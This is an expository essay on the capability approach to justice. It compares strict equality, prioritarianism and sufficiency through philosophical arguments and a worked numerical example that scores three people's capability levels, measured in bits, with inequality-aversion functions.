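# Equality, Priority and Sufficiency as Rules for Distributing Capability

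## Capability and the rules for sharing it

In political philosophy, a person's capability is the set of things they are really able to do or be, whether or not they choose them. Being able to read, move about town, see a doctor and stand for office are all capabilities. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed the idea in 1979 as a better measure of how well off people are than income or happiness. It has since spread well beyond philosophy. The United Nations Development Programme, for example, uses it as a broader alternative to economic measures such as national income per head.

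Anyone who accepts that capability matters still has to say how a society should share it. A government with a fixed budget for schools, clinics and wheelchair ramps could narrow the gaps between people, help those with the least, bring everyone up to a decent minimum, or give everyone the same start and let later differences depend on their choices. Each policy follows a different rule, and these rules often lead to different decisions in the same case.

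A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in politics. To have a capability, a person must be really able to achieve a functioning, which is a demanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates this with voting. A citizen with a legal right to vote still lacks the capability if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometers away and she has no transport, or if it is nearby but she risks violence by going. Someone who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning. Similarly, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could have eaten more.

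Capability is a set of combinations of options, not a tally of separate ones. The encyclopedia's example is a poor single parent who could take a job with long hours or stay at home to look after the children, but not both. Counting the two options separately would make her look better off than she is.

### Why Sen rejected utility, primary goods and income

In his Stanford University lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) assumed that his listeners wanted equality of something and asked what that should be. He tested the leading answers against the same case, a disabled person who gets less out of a given income than other people do.

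Utilitarians judge a distribution by its total utility, meaning pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. If everyone drew the same utility from income, maximizing the total would also equalize utility, which Sen called "egalitarianism by serendipity". But people differ, and Sen compared a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any income. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 units of income to divide, and that the wizard's utility is the square root of income while the disabled person's is half that. Total utility is largest when one more unit of income would add the same utility for either person, which happens when the wizard gets 80 units and the disabled person gets 20. The disabled person then has a quarter of the wizard's utility, compared with half under an equal split of income.

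Sen limited his objection to utilitarianism to people who have less utility in total and also gain less from each extra unit of income. Utilitarianism gives them a smaller income on top of their existing disadvantage. Some disabled people would gain more than others from an extra unit of income, and a utilitarian would give them more, so the objection does not apply to them.

One natural repair is to equalize total utility instead. With the same numbers, that reverses the split, giving 80 units to the disabled person and 20 to the wizard. Sen replied by supposing that the disabled person is no less happy than anybody else, because of a jolly disposition, modest hopes, or a religious faith that makes the hardship bearable. Under this rule the person would then have no claim to help, despite still being unable to get about. Such cases are realistic, because people who live with deprivation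 for years often stop wanting what they cannot expect to get, a pattern that philosophers call adaptive preference. The rule also errs in the opposite direction, because a person who needs champagne and caviar to reach an ordinary level of contentment would have a claim to extra income.

John Rawls had already moved away from utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he compared people by their primary goods, the things any rational person wants whatever their plans: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Under Rawls's principles, expensive tastes don't entitle anyone to a larger share, but neither does a disability if the disabled person has the same income and rights as everyone else. Sen called this "fetishism", meaning that it treats goods as the advantage itself, when the advantage lies in what a particular person can do with them.

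Rawls defended setting hard cases aside because he thought they could distract moral judgment by drawing attention to people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Robeyns (2011) recounts in *The Capability Approach* that he later argued that a theory of justice should first work for people whose needs and capacities fall within the normal range, and that philosophers could then try to extend it. This might answer an objection based only on severe disability, but Sen's objection was broader. People's needs vary with health, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and even body size, so equal goods produce unequal lives within the normal range too.

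Income, a primary good, has the same defect in a narrower form. Sen (1997) later argued in *From income inequality to economic inequality* that simple statistics of incomes and possessions leave out economic influences on people's well-being and freedom.

Sen concluded that all these measures lacked some notion of "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the social life of the community. Goods matter because they give people abilities, but people turn goods into abilities at different rates. Writers on capability call anything that affects this rate a conversion factor, and their usual example is a bicycle. How much mobility it gives its owner depends on personal factors, such as whether the owner is physically able to ride and has learned how, on social factors, such as whether local custom lets women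 cycle, and on environmental factors, such as whether there are decent roads.

If two people have equal incomes but one needs a wheelchair, she has to spend part of her income on the chair, and even then she can go only where there are ramps. A cash grant would cover the chair, but only changes to the buildings would let her get around more with it. Comparing the two people's incomes would not reveal the need for those changes.

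Rawls's followers object to measuring by capability. They argue that citizens with different ideas of a good life need a public standard of comparison that anybody can check, and that capabilities are too hard to observe to provide it. Robeyns reports two replies. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that capability does meet the public standard, and Richard Arneson holds that if justice requires a measure that fails the standard, we should reject the standard. The debate was already more than three decades old when Kelleher (2013) took it up in *Capabilities versus Resources*, and it remains unresolved. The choice among rules does not depend on settling it, because a defender of resources also has to decide whether to share them equally, by need, or up to a minimum.

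### The measure and the rule

According to Anderson (2010), in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, a theory of distributive justice has to specify both a metric and a rule. The metric is the kind of good that people have claims to, and the rule is how that good should be distributed. Two people can agree on the metric and disagree about the rule, as a strict egalitarian about income and a defender of a minimum income do. They can also apply the same rule to different goods.

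The capability approach supplies a measure that can be combined with different rules for distribution. Robeyns, borrowing a comparison from Arneson, likens a theory of justice to an engine and the capability approach to one of its parts; nobody can judge the engine from that part alone. Sen had made much the same point at the end of his lecture, noting that an index of basic capabilities could be used by someone who wants equality, someone who wants to put the worst-off first, or someone who simply adds up the index as a utilitarian adds up utility.

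Readers have often missed this, partly because the lecture's title seems to endorse equality. Others take the approach to be a theory of minimum thresholds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism*, for instance, describes capability approaches as sufficientarian, meaning that they aim at enough for everyone rather than equal amounts. The impression is understandable, because Nussbaum and Anderson both use thresholds, and their theories are among the best-known capability theories. Nussbaum's rests on a list of ten central capabilities, and Anderson's covers what people need to function as equal citizens. But Robeyns argues that their choice of a threshold does not show that the measure requires one. Sen himself never committed to a single rule, which she attributes to his preference for asking how to make actual situations less unjust over designing a perfectly just society.

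The Stanford entry also says that a capability theorist may be a strict egalitarian, a prioritarian or a sufficientarian. *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025), the April 2025 revision of that entry, still has a full section on what the approach needs before it becomes an account of social and distributive justice.

A distributive rule is a principle that ranks distributions of capability among people. Four such rules have shaped the debate. Under strict equality, a distribution is better the smaller the gaps between people. Under the priority view, or prioritarianism, a gain matters more the lower the recipient's absolute level. Defenders of sufficiency, or sufficientarians, hold that what matters is that everyone reaches a set threshold. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unfair when they come from luck and acceptable when they come from people's own choices.

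The plain sum is a useful comparison because it ignores distribution. It ranks outcomes by total capability, whoever holds it, just as utilitarianism ranks them by total utility. Sen's complaint about utilitarianism applies here too, because the smallest gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality.

### Four options for three people

To rank distributions numerically, these rules need each person's capability on a single scale, and there is no agreed way to construct one. Sen called the problem of combining different capabilities into an index a serious one. Robeyns finds the literature on capability and justice remarkably silent about it, but adds that Rawls's primary goods raise the same difficulty. Nussbaum denies that the capabilities on her list can be traded off against one another. Sen settles for partial rankings. People who disagree about whether a unit of literacy is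 worth a half or a fifth of a unit of health can still agree that one unit of literacy with two of health beats two of literacy with one of health. Many real comparisons could not be settled this way. A numerical example has to assume a common scale, so suppose that each person has a capability level, x, that means the same thing for everybody. It is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes the person can reliably reach. (Researchers have proposed a measure of this sort, called empowerment, for use in AI systems.) A person at level 1 can reach two outcomes, a person at level 2 can reach four, and a person at level 9 can reach 512.

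Now let persons A, B and C depend on a decision with four possible results.

| Option | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Option 4 ranks first by the sum, followed by options 2, 3 and 1. Compared with option 1, B and C each lose one bit under option 4, which halves the outcomes open to each of them from four to two. A gains seven bits, so the total rises by five. The ranking would be the same if B and C were the ones with the disability and A already had every advantage, because the sum does not depend on who holds what.

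The choice of unit can affect how options rank. When bits are added up, every doubling counts the same, so a move from two reachable outcomes to four weighs as much as a move from 256 to 512. Adding up the outcomes themselves would count the larger move 128 times as heavily and put option 4 much further ahead, with 516 outcomes against 40 for option 2. These four options rank in the same order either way, but this does not hold in general. For example, (3,3,1) and (5,1,1) tie at seven bits but total 18 and 36 outcomes.

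Option 3 involves a smaller conflict of the same type as option 4. Two people gain one bit each, and C loses one. There is no such conflict between options 1 and 2. A goes from four reachable outcomes to 32, while B and C keep the four they had. Option 2 is therefore a Pareto improvement on option 1, meaning it is better for one person and worse for none. The only difference for B and C is that A now has more than they do.

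## The case for equal capability

Moving from option 1 to option 2 gives A three more bits of capability and takes nothing from B or C. Anyone who thinks option 1 is better, even in one respect, has to explain what is wrong with a gap that does not make the people at the bottom worse off. Egalitarians give quite different explanations and disagree about which gaps matter.

### Basic capability equality

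At the end of the 1979 lecture, Sen gave the name "basic capability equality" to the view that people should be equally able to do certain basic things. The view rests on the case of a disabled person whose need for help getting about does not show up in measures of goods or utility. That case supports capability as the measure more strongly than it supports equality as the rule, because someone who only wants everybody to have enough mobility would help the disabled person too. Sen accepted that the weight of each ability depends on the society, and he called basic capability equality only "a partial guide" to the part of morality that deals with equality.

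In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) offered a more general argument, starting from the claim that nearly every theory of justice demands equality of something. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick want equal rights to liberty, and utilitarians give equal weight to everyone's gains and losses. Sen traced this to impartiality, since a theory that treated people as equals in no respect would look arbitrary and biased. If people should be equal in whatever matters most, and that is capability, then equal capability seems to follow.

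Sen nevertheless denied that justice must always demand equal capability, partly because procedures have to be fair too. Women tend to live longer than men when both get the same medical care. A health service that cared only about an equal capability to live long would therefore have a reason to give women worse care for the same illnesses, which Sen (2002), in *Why health equity?*, called morally unacceptable. An egalitarian could reply that we should equalize people's whole capability, and that women often have less capability in other respects. But this reply would fail in a society where women's other capabilities matched men's, and giving women worse care there would seem just as wrong.

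*The Idea of Justice* gives three more reasons to treat equality of capability as one demand of justice among several. People can have claims based on effort, as when one of three children quarreling over a flute is the one who made it. Sen's rankings of capability are partial, so they often don't settle which of two people has more. And a policy that expands everyone's capabilities has some merit even if the gaps between people don't change.

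### Bad in itself, or unjust

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two kinds of egalitarians. Telic egalitarians (from the Greek for "goal") think it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians (from the Greek for "duty") think we should aim for equality for some other moral reason, usually justice. They object to how an inequality came about, and they think injustice always involves wrongdoing.

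Parfit tested the telic view with a Divided World, in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic and neither half of humanity knows the other exists. Either one half is at level 100 and the other at 200, for an average of 150, or everyone is at 145. The inequality in the first case cannot cause envy or put anyone in another's power. Anyone who prefers the equal world because it is equal must therefore think inequality bad in itself.

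A consistent telic egalitarian should also regret that Inca peasants were worse off than people alive today. Some hold instead that inequality is bad in itself only between people who have some contact with each other. Parfit found that view coherent but implausible. The usual bad effects of inequality depend on contact, so people who hold this view are probably objecting to those effects rather than to inequality itself.

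Telic and deontic egalitarians also differ about natural misfortune. If someone is born with a disability, a telic egalitarian can regret the resulting inequality even when nobody caused it and nobody can remove it. A deontic egalitarian sees no injustice in genetic chance, but may see one in a town's failure to build ramps. The deontic view fits many everyday complaints about unequal treatment. Sen gave the example of a woman who should earn as much as the men in her job because she does the same work, whatever the effect on her well-being.

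In option 2, a telic egalitarian thinks the three-bit gap makes the outcome worse, however the gap arose. For a deontic egalitarian, whether the gap is unjust depends on how it arose. It is unjust if a city council spent public money on A alone when B and C had the same claim to it, but it may not be if A was merely lucky.

### Comparative fairness

Parfit's telic egalitarian says that inequality is bad but not much about why. The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks it is bad because it is unfair. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he holds that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. In an example from the talk *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), Andrea gets one piece of candy and Rebecca gets two, and Andrea at once protests that this is unfair. She is objecting to Rebecca's share as much as her own, and she would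 not have this objection if both had one piece.

Temkin's *Equality as Comparative Fairness* (2015) distinguishes equality as comparability, which concerns how people fare relative to one another, from equality as universality and equality as impartiality. A utilitarian who gives everyone's gains the same weight is impartial, but does not mind how large the gaps between people become.

Comparative fairness also makes sense of the guilt or shame that some well-off egalitarians feel. Temkin thinks egalitarians have reason to be troubled by their own good fortune as such. People who care only about how badly the worse-off are doing have no such reason, though they do have reason to regret the hardship and that they and their society do too little about it.

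Temkin's "unfair" means more than "unequal", because he excludes gaps that people deserve or have chosen. Luck egalitarians develop this restriction into a rule of their own. A skeptic who suspects that the two words mean the same thing has a better point about gaps that nobody caused. In the Divided World, Temkin has to say that a situation can be unfair even though nobody has treated anyone unfairly. The candy example cannot establish that, because someone handed out the candy.

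### What inequality does to relations between people

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the most plausible egalitarian view is neither telic nor deontic in Parfit's sense. Drawing on John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel, he argues that inequality stigmatizes people with less, gives some people power over others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility, and undermines the friendly relations people can have as equals.

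This makes equality valuable for its effects, but O'Neill distinguishes his view from the utilitarian preference for equal incomes. Utilitarians favor equal incomes when an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, not because they value equality itself. The harms O'Neill lists are all ways in which people fail to live together as equals. He treats the relief of suffering separately, as a humanitarian reason for reducing inequality that someone who does not value equality could share.

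In Parfit's cases, relational egalitarians therefore have no egalitarian objection to the Divided World or to the inequality between Inca peasants and people today, though they can regret the peasants' suffering. They do object to inequality that follows an earthquake or a famine, because people who have lost everything can end up dependent on their neighbors even if no one wronged them.

O'Neill thinks it plausible that, as a "deep social fact", reducing inequality almost always improves relations between people, and that such improvements are generally possible only when inequality falls. If so, his view calls for narrower gaps almost as reliably as the telic view does. It gives less reason to object to small gaps, or to advantages that bring neither status nor power. Whether option 2 is objectionable on this view depends on what A can do with the extra capability. Control over B's job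 would make it objectionable, but a wider choice of holidays probably would not. The same concern with how citizens stand to one another leads Anderson to defend a threshold, so relational reasons do not always lead to equal shares.

### The vote, political voice and legal standing

Even people who otherwise want only enough for everyone tend to demand equal shares of some capabilities. Nussbaum takes no position in her theory on inequality above its thresholds, but in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) she concedes that an adequate share of some central capabilities has to be an equal one. A country that gave women half as many votes as men would show them manifest disrespect, however generous the minimum it guaranteed.

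Nussbaum extends the point to all political entitlements and to religious freedom. If employers arrange the working week around the Christian holy day, and then fire Jews and Seventh-day Adventists who refuse to work on Saturday, those workers have some religious freedom but less than the majority. Education comes close to the same status, since clearly unequal schooling seems unfair even when every child is above the minimum. But she thinks decent, ample housing may be enough, and that insisting on the same housing for everyone might treat possessions as more important than they are.

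One reason for equal votes is that the worth of a vote depends on how many votes other people have. If a government gave every man a second vote, women could still vote as before, but they would have less influence over the result. So no fixed number of votes is enough regardless of how many other people have. Legal standing works similarly, because a right to testify is worth little to someone whose opponent's word always counts for more.

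This does not explain the religious case, since Christians' freedom to keep Sunday takes nothing from people who keep Saturday. Nussbaum instead appeals to respect, arguing that an unequal distribution of political entitlements insults the dignity of those who get less. O'Neill reports a related argument from Scanlon that if people have the same claim on an institution for some benefit, and the institution has a duty to meet all their claims, it must give them the same amount unless it has a special justification. Citizens plausibly have the same claim on their state for a vote and a hearing in court.

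The philosopher Bernard Williams also gave a political reason for equality in his London Review of Books review of Sen's *Inequality Reexamined*. He argued that modern states can no longer rest their authority on myth or tradition. In his view, unless people genuinely feel that society gives them equal consideration, they have no good reason to obey and cooperate, and the state must rely on coercion or habit.

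These arguments for equality in particular capabilities can also support limits on other capabilities. Rawls thought elections become unfair when a wealthy few dominate them, so equal political voice may require limits on wealth. But the arguments do not show that people's overall capability should be equal, and a single measure of overall capability can hide the inequalities they object to. Someone with half a vote and many consumer choices could have the same overall capability, in bits, as someone with a full vote and fewer choices.

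### Measuring the gap

Strict equality, unlike these more selective views, applies to people's whole capability levels. By itself, the idea of equality implies only that perfectly equal distributions are best. It does not rank unequal ones, as Sen noted about equality of utility, so strict equality also requires a measure of how far apart people are.

The simplest measure of inequality is the range, the highest level minus the lowest. Another is the total of pairwise differences, which adds up the gaps between every two people in the group. According to Rabinowicz's *The size of inequality and its badness*, the size of the gap between two people depends only on their two levels, though how bad the gap is may be a separate question.

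| Option | Levels (A, B, C) | Range | Total of pairwise differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 1, 1 | 8 | 16 |

Strict equality ranks option 1 first, followed by options 3, 2 and 4. With three people, the two measures always give the same ranking. The middle person's distances from the top and the bottom add up to the range, so the three gaps total twice the range.

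In larger groups the measures can give different results. If one person in a group of 100 is at level 1 and the rest are at level 5, the range is 4 and the total of the differences between pairs is 396. If fifty people are at level 1 and fifty at level 5, the range is still 4, but the total is 10,000. The range depends only on the highest and lowest levels, so it is unaffected by people between them or by the number of people at the bottom.

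The choice of unit also affects how unequal two worlds appear. Temkin compares a world where some people are at 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one where they are at 20 and 10, and finds it hard to deny that the first is more unequal. If those numbers counted the outcomes people could reach, the two worlds would be equally unequal when measured in bits, because the better-off in each can reach twice as many outcomes, which is one more bit.

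Strict equality has some unattractive results. It ranks option 3 above option 2, although C has half as many outcomes under option 3. It ranks a distribution with everyone at level 2 equal to one with everyone at level 1. It also ranks option 1 above option 2 although nobody is better off under option 1, which exposes it to the leveling-down objection.

### Weighing equality against the total

Few egalitarians accept strict equality as a complete rule. Temkin calls equality one ideal among others, and Sen wants more capability as well as a fairer distribution of it. Williams pointed out that Sen's two aims can conflict. A tax that funds mobility support for disabled people also reduces taxpayers' choices, and the gain in freedom may not exceed the loss. Sen accepted some losses of this kind, but not a severe fall in advantaged people's productivity for a marginal gain to disadvantaged people.

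Parfit used the term "pluralist egalitarianism" for views that value both equality and the sum of benefits. He compared an outcome in which everyone is at 150 with two alternatives. In the first, half the people are at 199 and half at 200. In the second, half are at 101 and half at 200. A pure egalitarian ranks the equal outcome first, and a utilitarian ranks it last. Most pluralists rank it second, because the first alternative has a much larger total with very little inequality, while the second has a slightly larger total with a lot of inequality.

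A mixed view can score each of the four options by taking its average level and subtracting w times its range. Here w is how much average capability a person would give up to narrow the range by one bit. Option 4 comes first if w is below about 0.13, option 2 if w is between about 0.13 and one third, and option 1 if w is higher. Option 3 never comes first.

Parfit saw no principled way to choose the weight. He asked how high N would have to be for half the people at N and half at 200 to be better than everyone at 150, and thought this might be hard to answer for values between about 120 and 150. On the formula above, break-even points of 120 and 150 correspond to weights of one eighth and one half. Someone unsure across that whole range could not rule out any of options 1, 2 and 4.

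## The case for priority to those with least

A person can prefer a smaller total that leaves the badly off with more without objecting to gaps between people. Thomas Nagel described a family with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. In the city the disabled child could get special treatment, and in a suburb the healthy child would flourish. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) adds numbers to the example. If the family moves to the city, the healthy child is at level 20 and the disabled child at 10. If it moves to the suburb, they are at 25 and 9. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and called moving to the city an egalitarian decision.

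Parfit doubted that equality was Nagel's real reason for helping the disabled child. He suspected that Nagel would find it just as urgent to help the child if there were no healthier sibling. If so, Nagel held what Parfit called the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

Prioritarians hold that a benefit to someone at a low level matters more because the level is low, whether or not anybody else is higher. Their view is easy to mistake for a kind of egalitarianism, so Parfit compared it to the effect of altitude. People high up find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if everyone else were up there with them. B has two bits in both option 1 and option 2, so for a prioritarian B's claim to help is equally strong in both, even though A is three bits ahead in option 2.

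Utilitarians favor the badly off only when the badly off gain more from the same help. Parfit's prioritarians would help them even when they gain less. But this priority is not absolute, since a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a small one to the worse-off.

The priority view explains several egalitarian judgments without assuming that inequality is bad. In the Divided World, a prioritarian can prefer the equal outcome because gains to the worse off count for more than larger losses to the better off. Prioritarians also avoid the leveling-down objection. Parfit (2012) pointed out in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that they need not work out how bad different patterns of inequality are.

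None of this explains why a benefit should count for more when it goes to someone badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an argument from Matthew Adler, who co-wrote the entry. Between any two outcomes, each person has a claim to the one in which they are better off. Suppose a policy would take three units from Iris, who is well off, and give them to Juan, who is not. They have the same amount at stake, so if how well off they are affects the strength of their claims at all, Juan's claim must be stronger. A utilitarian will reply that it has no effect and that their claims are equally strong. Adler's argument will not persuade someone who finds that reply natural, though few people would find it natural in Nagel's case.

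### Adding up weighted levels

The formal version of the priority view gives each distribution a score:

value = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the first person's level, and so on. The function f is strictly increasing, so more capability always adds value. It is also strictly concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before. If f were a straight line, the formula would be the plain sum. Many functions have the right shape, so the priority view is a family of rules that differ in how much extra weight they give to people at the bottom.

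Two conditions distinguish this family. One is the Pigou–Dalton condition, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It holds that moving some amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the transfer narrows the gap between them, loses nothing and affects nobody else. Moving one bit from A to B in option 2 would change (5,2,2) to (4,3,2). Both total nine bits, so the plain sum ranks them as equal, while any strictly concave f ranks (4,3,2) higher.

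The other condition is separability, meaning that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better. Some rules that favor the worse-off violate it. One of them multiplies the lowest level by three, the middle level by two and the highest by one, and adds the results. The encyclopedia applies this rule to a choice between leaving Able at 50 and Baker at 100 and moving them to 54 and 90. Which option scores higher depends on the level of a third person, Rick, whom the choice does not affect and who may live on another planet. If Rick is at 70, the change raises the score from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, the change lowers it from 230 to 228.

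Parfit had made a similar complaint about judging outcomes by average well-being. On that rule, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, but he thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to the decision. Separability also has a practical advantage, because a council can build a clinic without first finding out how everyone else in the world is doing. Egalitarians who value comparative fairness reject separability, since they think a person's claim depends on how others fare.

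Only one more substantive condition, continuity, is needed to single out the priority view. It requires that a very small change in people's levels never reverses a clear ranking. Any rule that satisfies all three conditions, ignores people's identities and counts a gain to one person at no one's expense as an improvement must rank distributions by a sum of concave functions.

Leximin meets all of these conditions except continuity. It compares the lowest levels first and moves to the next lowest only to break a tie. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) notes that leximin ranks (1,3) above (1,2), but the ranking reverses if the first person in (1,3) loses any amount, however small. In the encyclopedia's medical version, a group of people and a man called Darsh all have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. Leximin requires using a pill to stop his headaches from getting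 slightly worse rather than to cure everyone else, however many they are.

The formula does not show why someone accepts the ranking it produces. The decomposition theorem implies that any ranking by a concave sum is also a ranking by the total minus some measure of inequality. A pluralist egalitarian who uses that measure would therefore agree with a prioritarian about every pair of outcomes and differ only in their reasons.

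### Two families of weights

Economists mostly use two families of functions for f. The Atkinson family, named after Anthony Atkinson, has the form f(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of x when γ is 1. The parameter γ sets the strength of the priority. A small gain to someone at half another person's level counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to the other person, wherever the two are on the scale. Economists call this property constant relative aversion to inequality, and it means that doubling everyone's level never changes the ranking of distributions.

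In the Kolm–Pollak family, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, the relative weight on two people depends on the difference between their levels, not the ratio. The family uses the function f(x) = −2^(−ξx), where ξ (xi) is the inequality aversion parameter. The same form appears in a proposed objective for AI systems. Each bit that separates two people multiplies the relative weight on the worse-off one by 2^ξ. When ξ is 1, a small gain at level 2 counts eight times as much as the same gain at level 5. Adding one bit to everyone's level never changes the ranking of distributions.

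Nagel's case shows how strong the priority may have to be. With γ at 1, the Atkinson formula ranks options by the sum of logarithms, which gives the same order as ranking by the product. The suburb still ranks higher, because 25 times 9 is more than 20 times 10. The city ranks higher only when γ is above about 1.9. Parfit meant his figures only as a rough indication, but a mild priority would not support the choice that he and Nagel found natural.

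Surveys suggest that many people favor a stronger priority than this, at least for income. According to *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano 2024), a survey of students found an average aversion of 2.9, and a representative sample in Ontario gave 3.27. But the answers may depend on how researchers frame the question. A value of 2 means that a tiny transfer to someone with half the donor's income is worth making even if three quarters of it is wasted, which sounds extreme. For larger transfers, the same value fits a more moderate principle, on which a donor who starts out twice as rich gives up two dollars for every dollar the recipient gains.

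Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a different test. Two people start at the same level, and one gains without limit. The test is how much the other can lose before the change stops being an improvement. Under the Atkinson formula with γ at 1 or below, that person can lose everything, which Fleurbaey and Zambrano find hard to defend, though applied work often uses values of 0.5 and 1. With γ at 2 the person must keep at least half of the starting level, and with γ at 3 about 70 percent. Under the Kolm–Pollak formula the person can lose at most a fixed amount, 1/ξ bits in the notation here. Someone with ten bits can lose one bit when ξ is 1, and two bits when ξ is one half.

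A fixed amount leaves people near the bottom exposed. With ξ at 1, a person with one bit or less has no protection and could end up at zero bits, with only one reachable outcome and so no choice. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this a serious disadvantage of the Kolm–Pollak family, though a high ξ confines it to people already close to zero.

The Atkinson family has a different weakness. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, note that its standard form needs a well-being scale with a real zero, as length has and temperature in Celsius does not, because ratios are meaningless without one. Nebel shows that if a planner simply puts zero at the worst level on offer, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others is better. For example, if Ann and Bob are equally miserable and the planner can give each of them one unit or give Bob three, the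 levels are (1,1) or (0,3), and with γ at one half the equal gift wins. If a third option would make both of them 100 units worse off, zero moves down to that level, the original options become (101,101) and (100,103), and giving Bob three units wins.

Measuring capability in bits avoids this problem, because zero bits has a definite meaning and nobody can have fewer. Either family could therefore rank the four options, though only the Kolm–Pollak ranking would stay the same if zero were put somewhere else. Nebel argues that a rule should apply to quantities with units, not to bare numbers. On that approach ξ is a number per bit, so someone who measured capability in half-bits would have to halve ξ to get the same ranking.

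### Scoring the four options

With ξ at 1, a person at level x contributes −2^(−x), so the best option has the lowest total of 2^(−x). Option 1 has three people at level 2, for a total of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The totals for options 2, 3 and 4 are 0.53, 0.75 and 1.00. Option 2 therefore ranks first, options 1 and 3 tie for second, and option 4 ranks last.

Options 1 and 3 tie because each bit has twice the weight of the next one up, so one person's loss of a bit cancels two people's gains of the next. In a move from option 1 to option 3, A and B each lower the total by an eighth by going from two bits to three, and C raises it by a quarter by dropping from two bits to one.

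These totals are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert each into the level that would be equally good if everyone had it. For option 2, (5,2,2), that level is 2.50 bits with ξ at 1, although the average is three bits.

| Option | Levels | Average | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 5 | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 2 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.70 | 2.50 | 2.12 | 2 |
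| 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1 |
| 4 | 9, 1, 1 | 3.67 | 3.21 | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 1 |

As ξ approaches zero, the curve of f becomes almost straight between one bit and nine, and the equivalent level approaches the average. The four options then rank as they do under the plain sum, with option 4 first. This order already holds when ξ is below about 0.18.

As ξ grows, the people with the lowest levels increasingly determine the score. When ξ is 10, someone at level 1 adds about a thousand times as much to the total of 2^(−ξx) as someone at level 2. The equivalent level approaches the lowest level, which is all that maximin uses to rank options. Maximin therefore ties options 1 and 2, whose lowest levels are both two bits. The formula ranks option 2 higher at every finite ξ, because A's three extra bits always raise the equivalent level. In the limit, it ranks options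 as leximin does. For these four options, it gives leximin's order of 2, 1, 3, 4 as soon as ξ exceeds 1.

Option 2 comes first for every ξ above about 0.18. Option 1, which is best under strict equality, never comes first, because A does better in option 2 and nobody does worse. The Atkinson family also ranks option 2 first once γ exceeds about 0.45. A prioritarian can therefore choose among these options without being sure how strong the priority should be, as long as it is more than slight.

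Option 4 tests Parfit's remark that priority is not absolute. With ξ at 1, B and C alone contribute 1.00 to its total, already above option 1's 0.75, so option 4 would come last even if A had a million bits. No single person's gain can make up for those losses, because f never rises above zero, but gains to enough people can. If someone falls from two bits to one, the total rises by a quarter. A person at level 5 can lower it by at most one thirty-second, so it takes at least nine such people, all with very large gains, to justify the loss. Leximin would forbid the loss however many people gained.

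### What makes two benefits equal

Parfit's figures assume, as he stated openly, that a rise from 9 to 10 is as great a benefit as a rise from 99 to 100. Without this assumption, the claim that benefits at the bottom have extra weight is empty, since a benefit that counts for more might simply be larger. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, doubts that the priority view is intelligible. The encyclopedia's account of the worry applies f to each of a prioritarian's levels of well-being and calls the results people's true levels. The prioritarian ranking is then the plain sum of these new levels, so the prioritarian has become a utilitarian with a different measure of well-being.

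To resist this, a prioritarian needs an independent way to tell when two benefits are equal. The most exact one available comes from choices under risk. Suppose a rational person who considers only her own good is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and an even chance of a bad outcome or a good one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to build a scale from such preferences. The scale places the middling outcome halfway between the other two, so the step from bad to middling is, by construction, as large a benefit as the step from middling to good.

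On that scale, the priority view looks hard to justify. In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, Otsuka argues that a person's preferences already include all the caution about bad outcomes that is rational for her. Anyone who applies a concave f adds more caution on her behalf, and may choose for her what she would rationally refuse for herself. Otsuka uses cases that affect only one person, where no one else has a competing claim. He does not deny that there may be good reason to help the worse-off child in Nagel's two-child case.

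Suppose A, B and C would each be almost indifferent between two bits for certain and an even chance of one bit or nine, as someone whose personal good followed −2^(−x) would be. For such people, the scores above are simply totals of how well off they are, and a utilitarian would pick option 2 with no special concern for the badly off. We therefore can't tell from the ranking of the four options whether it reflects moral priority or the fact that extra bits do these people less and less good.

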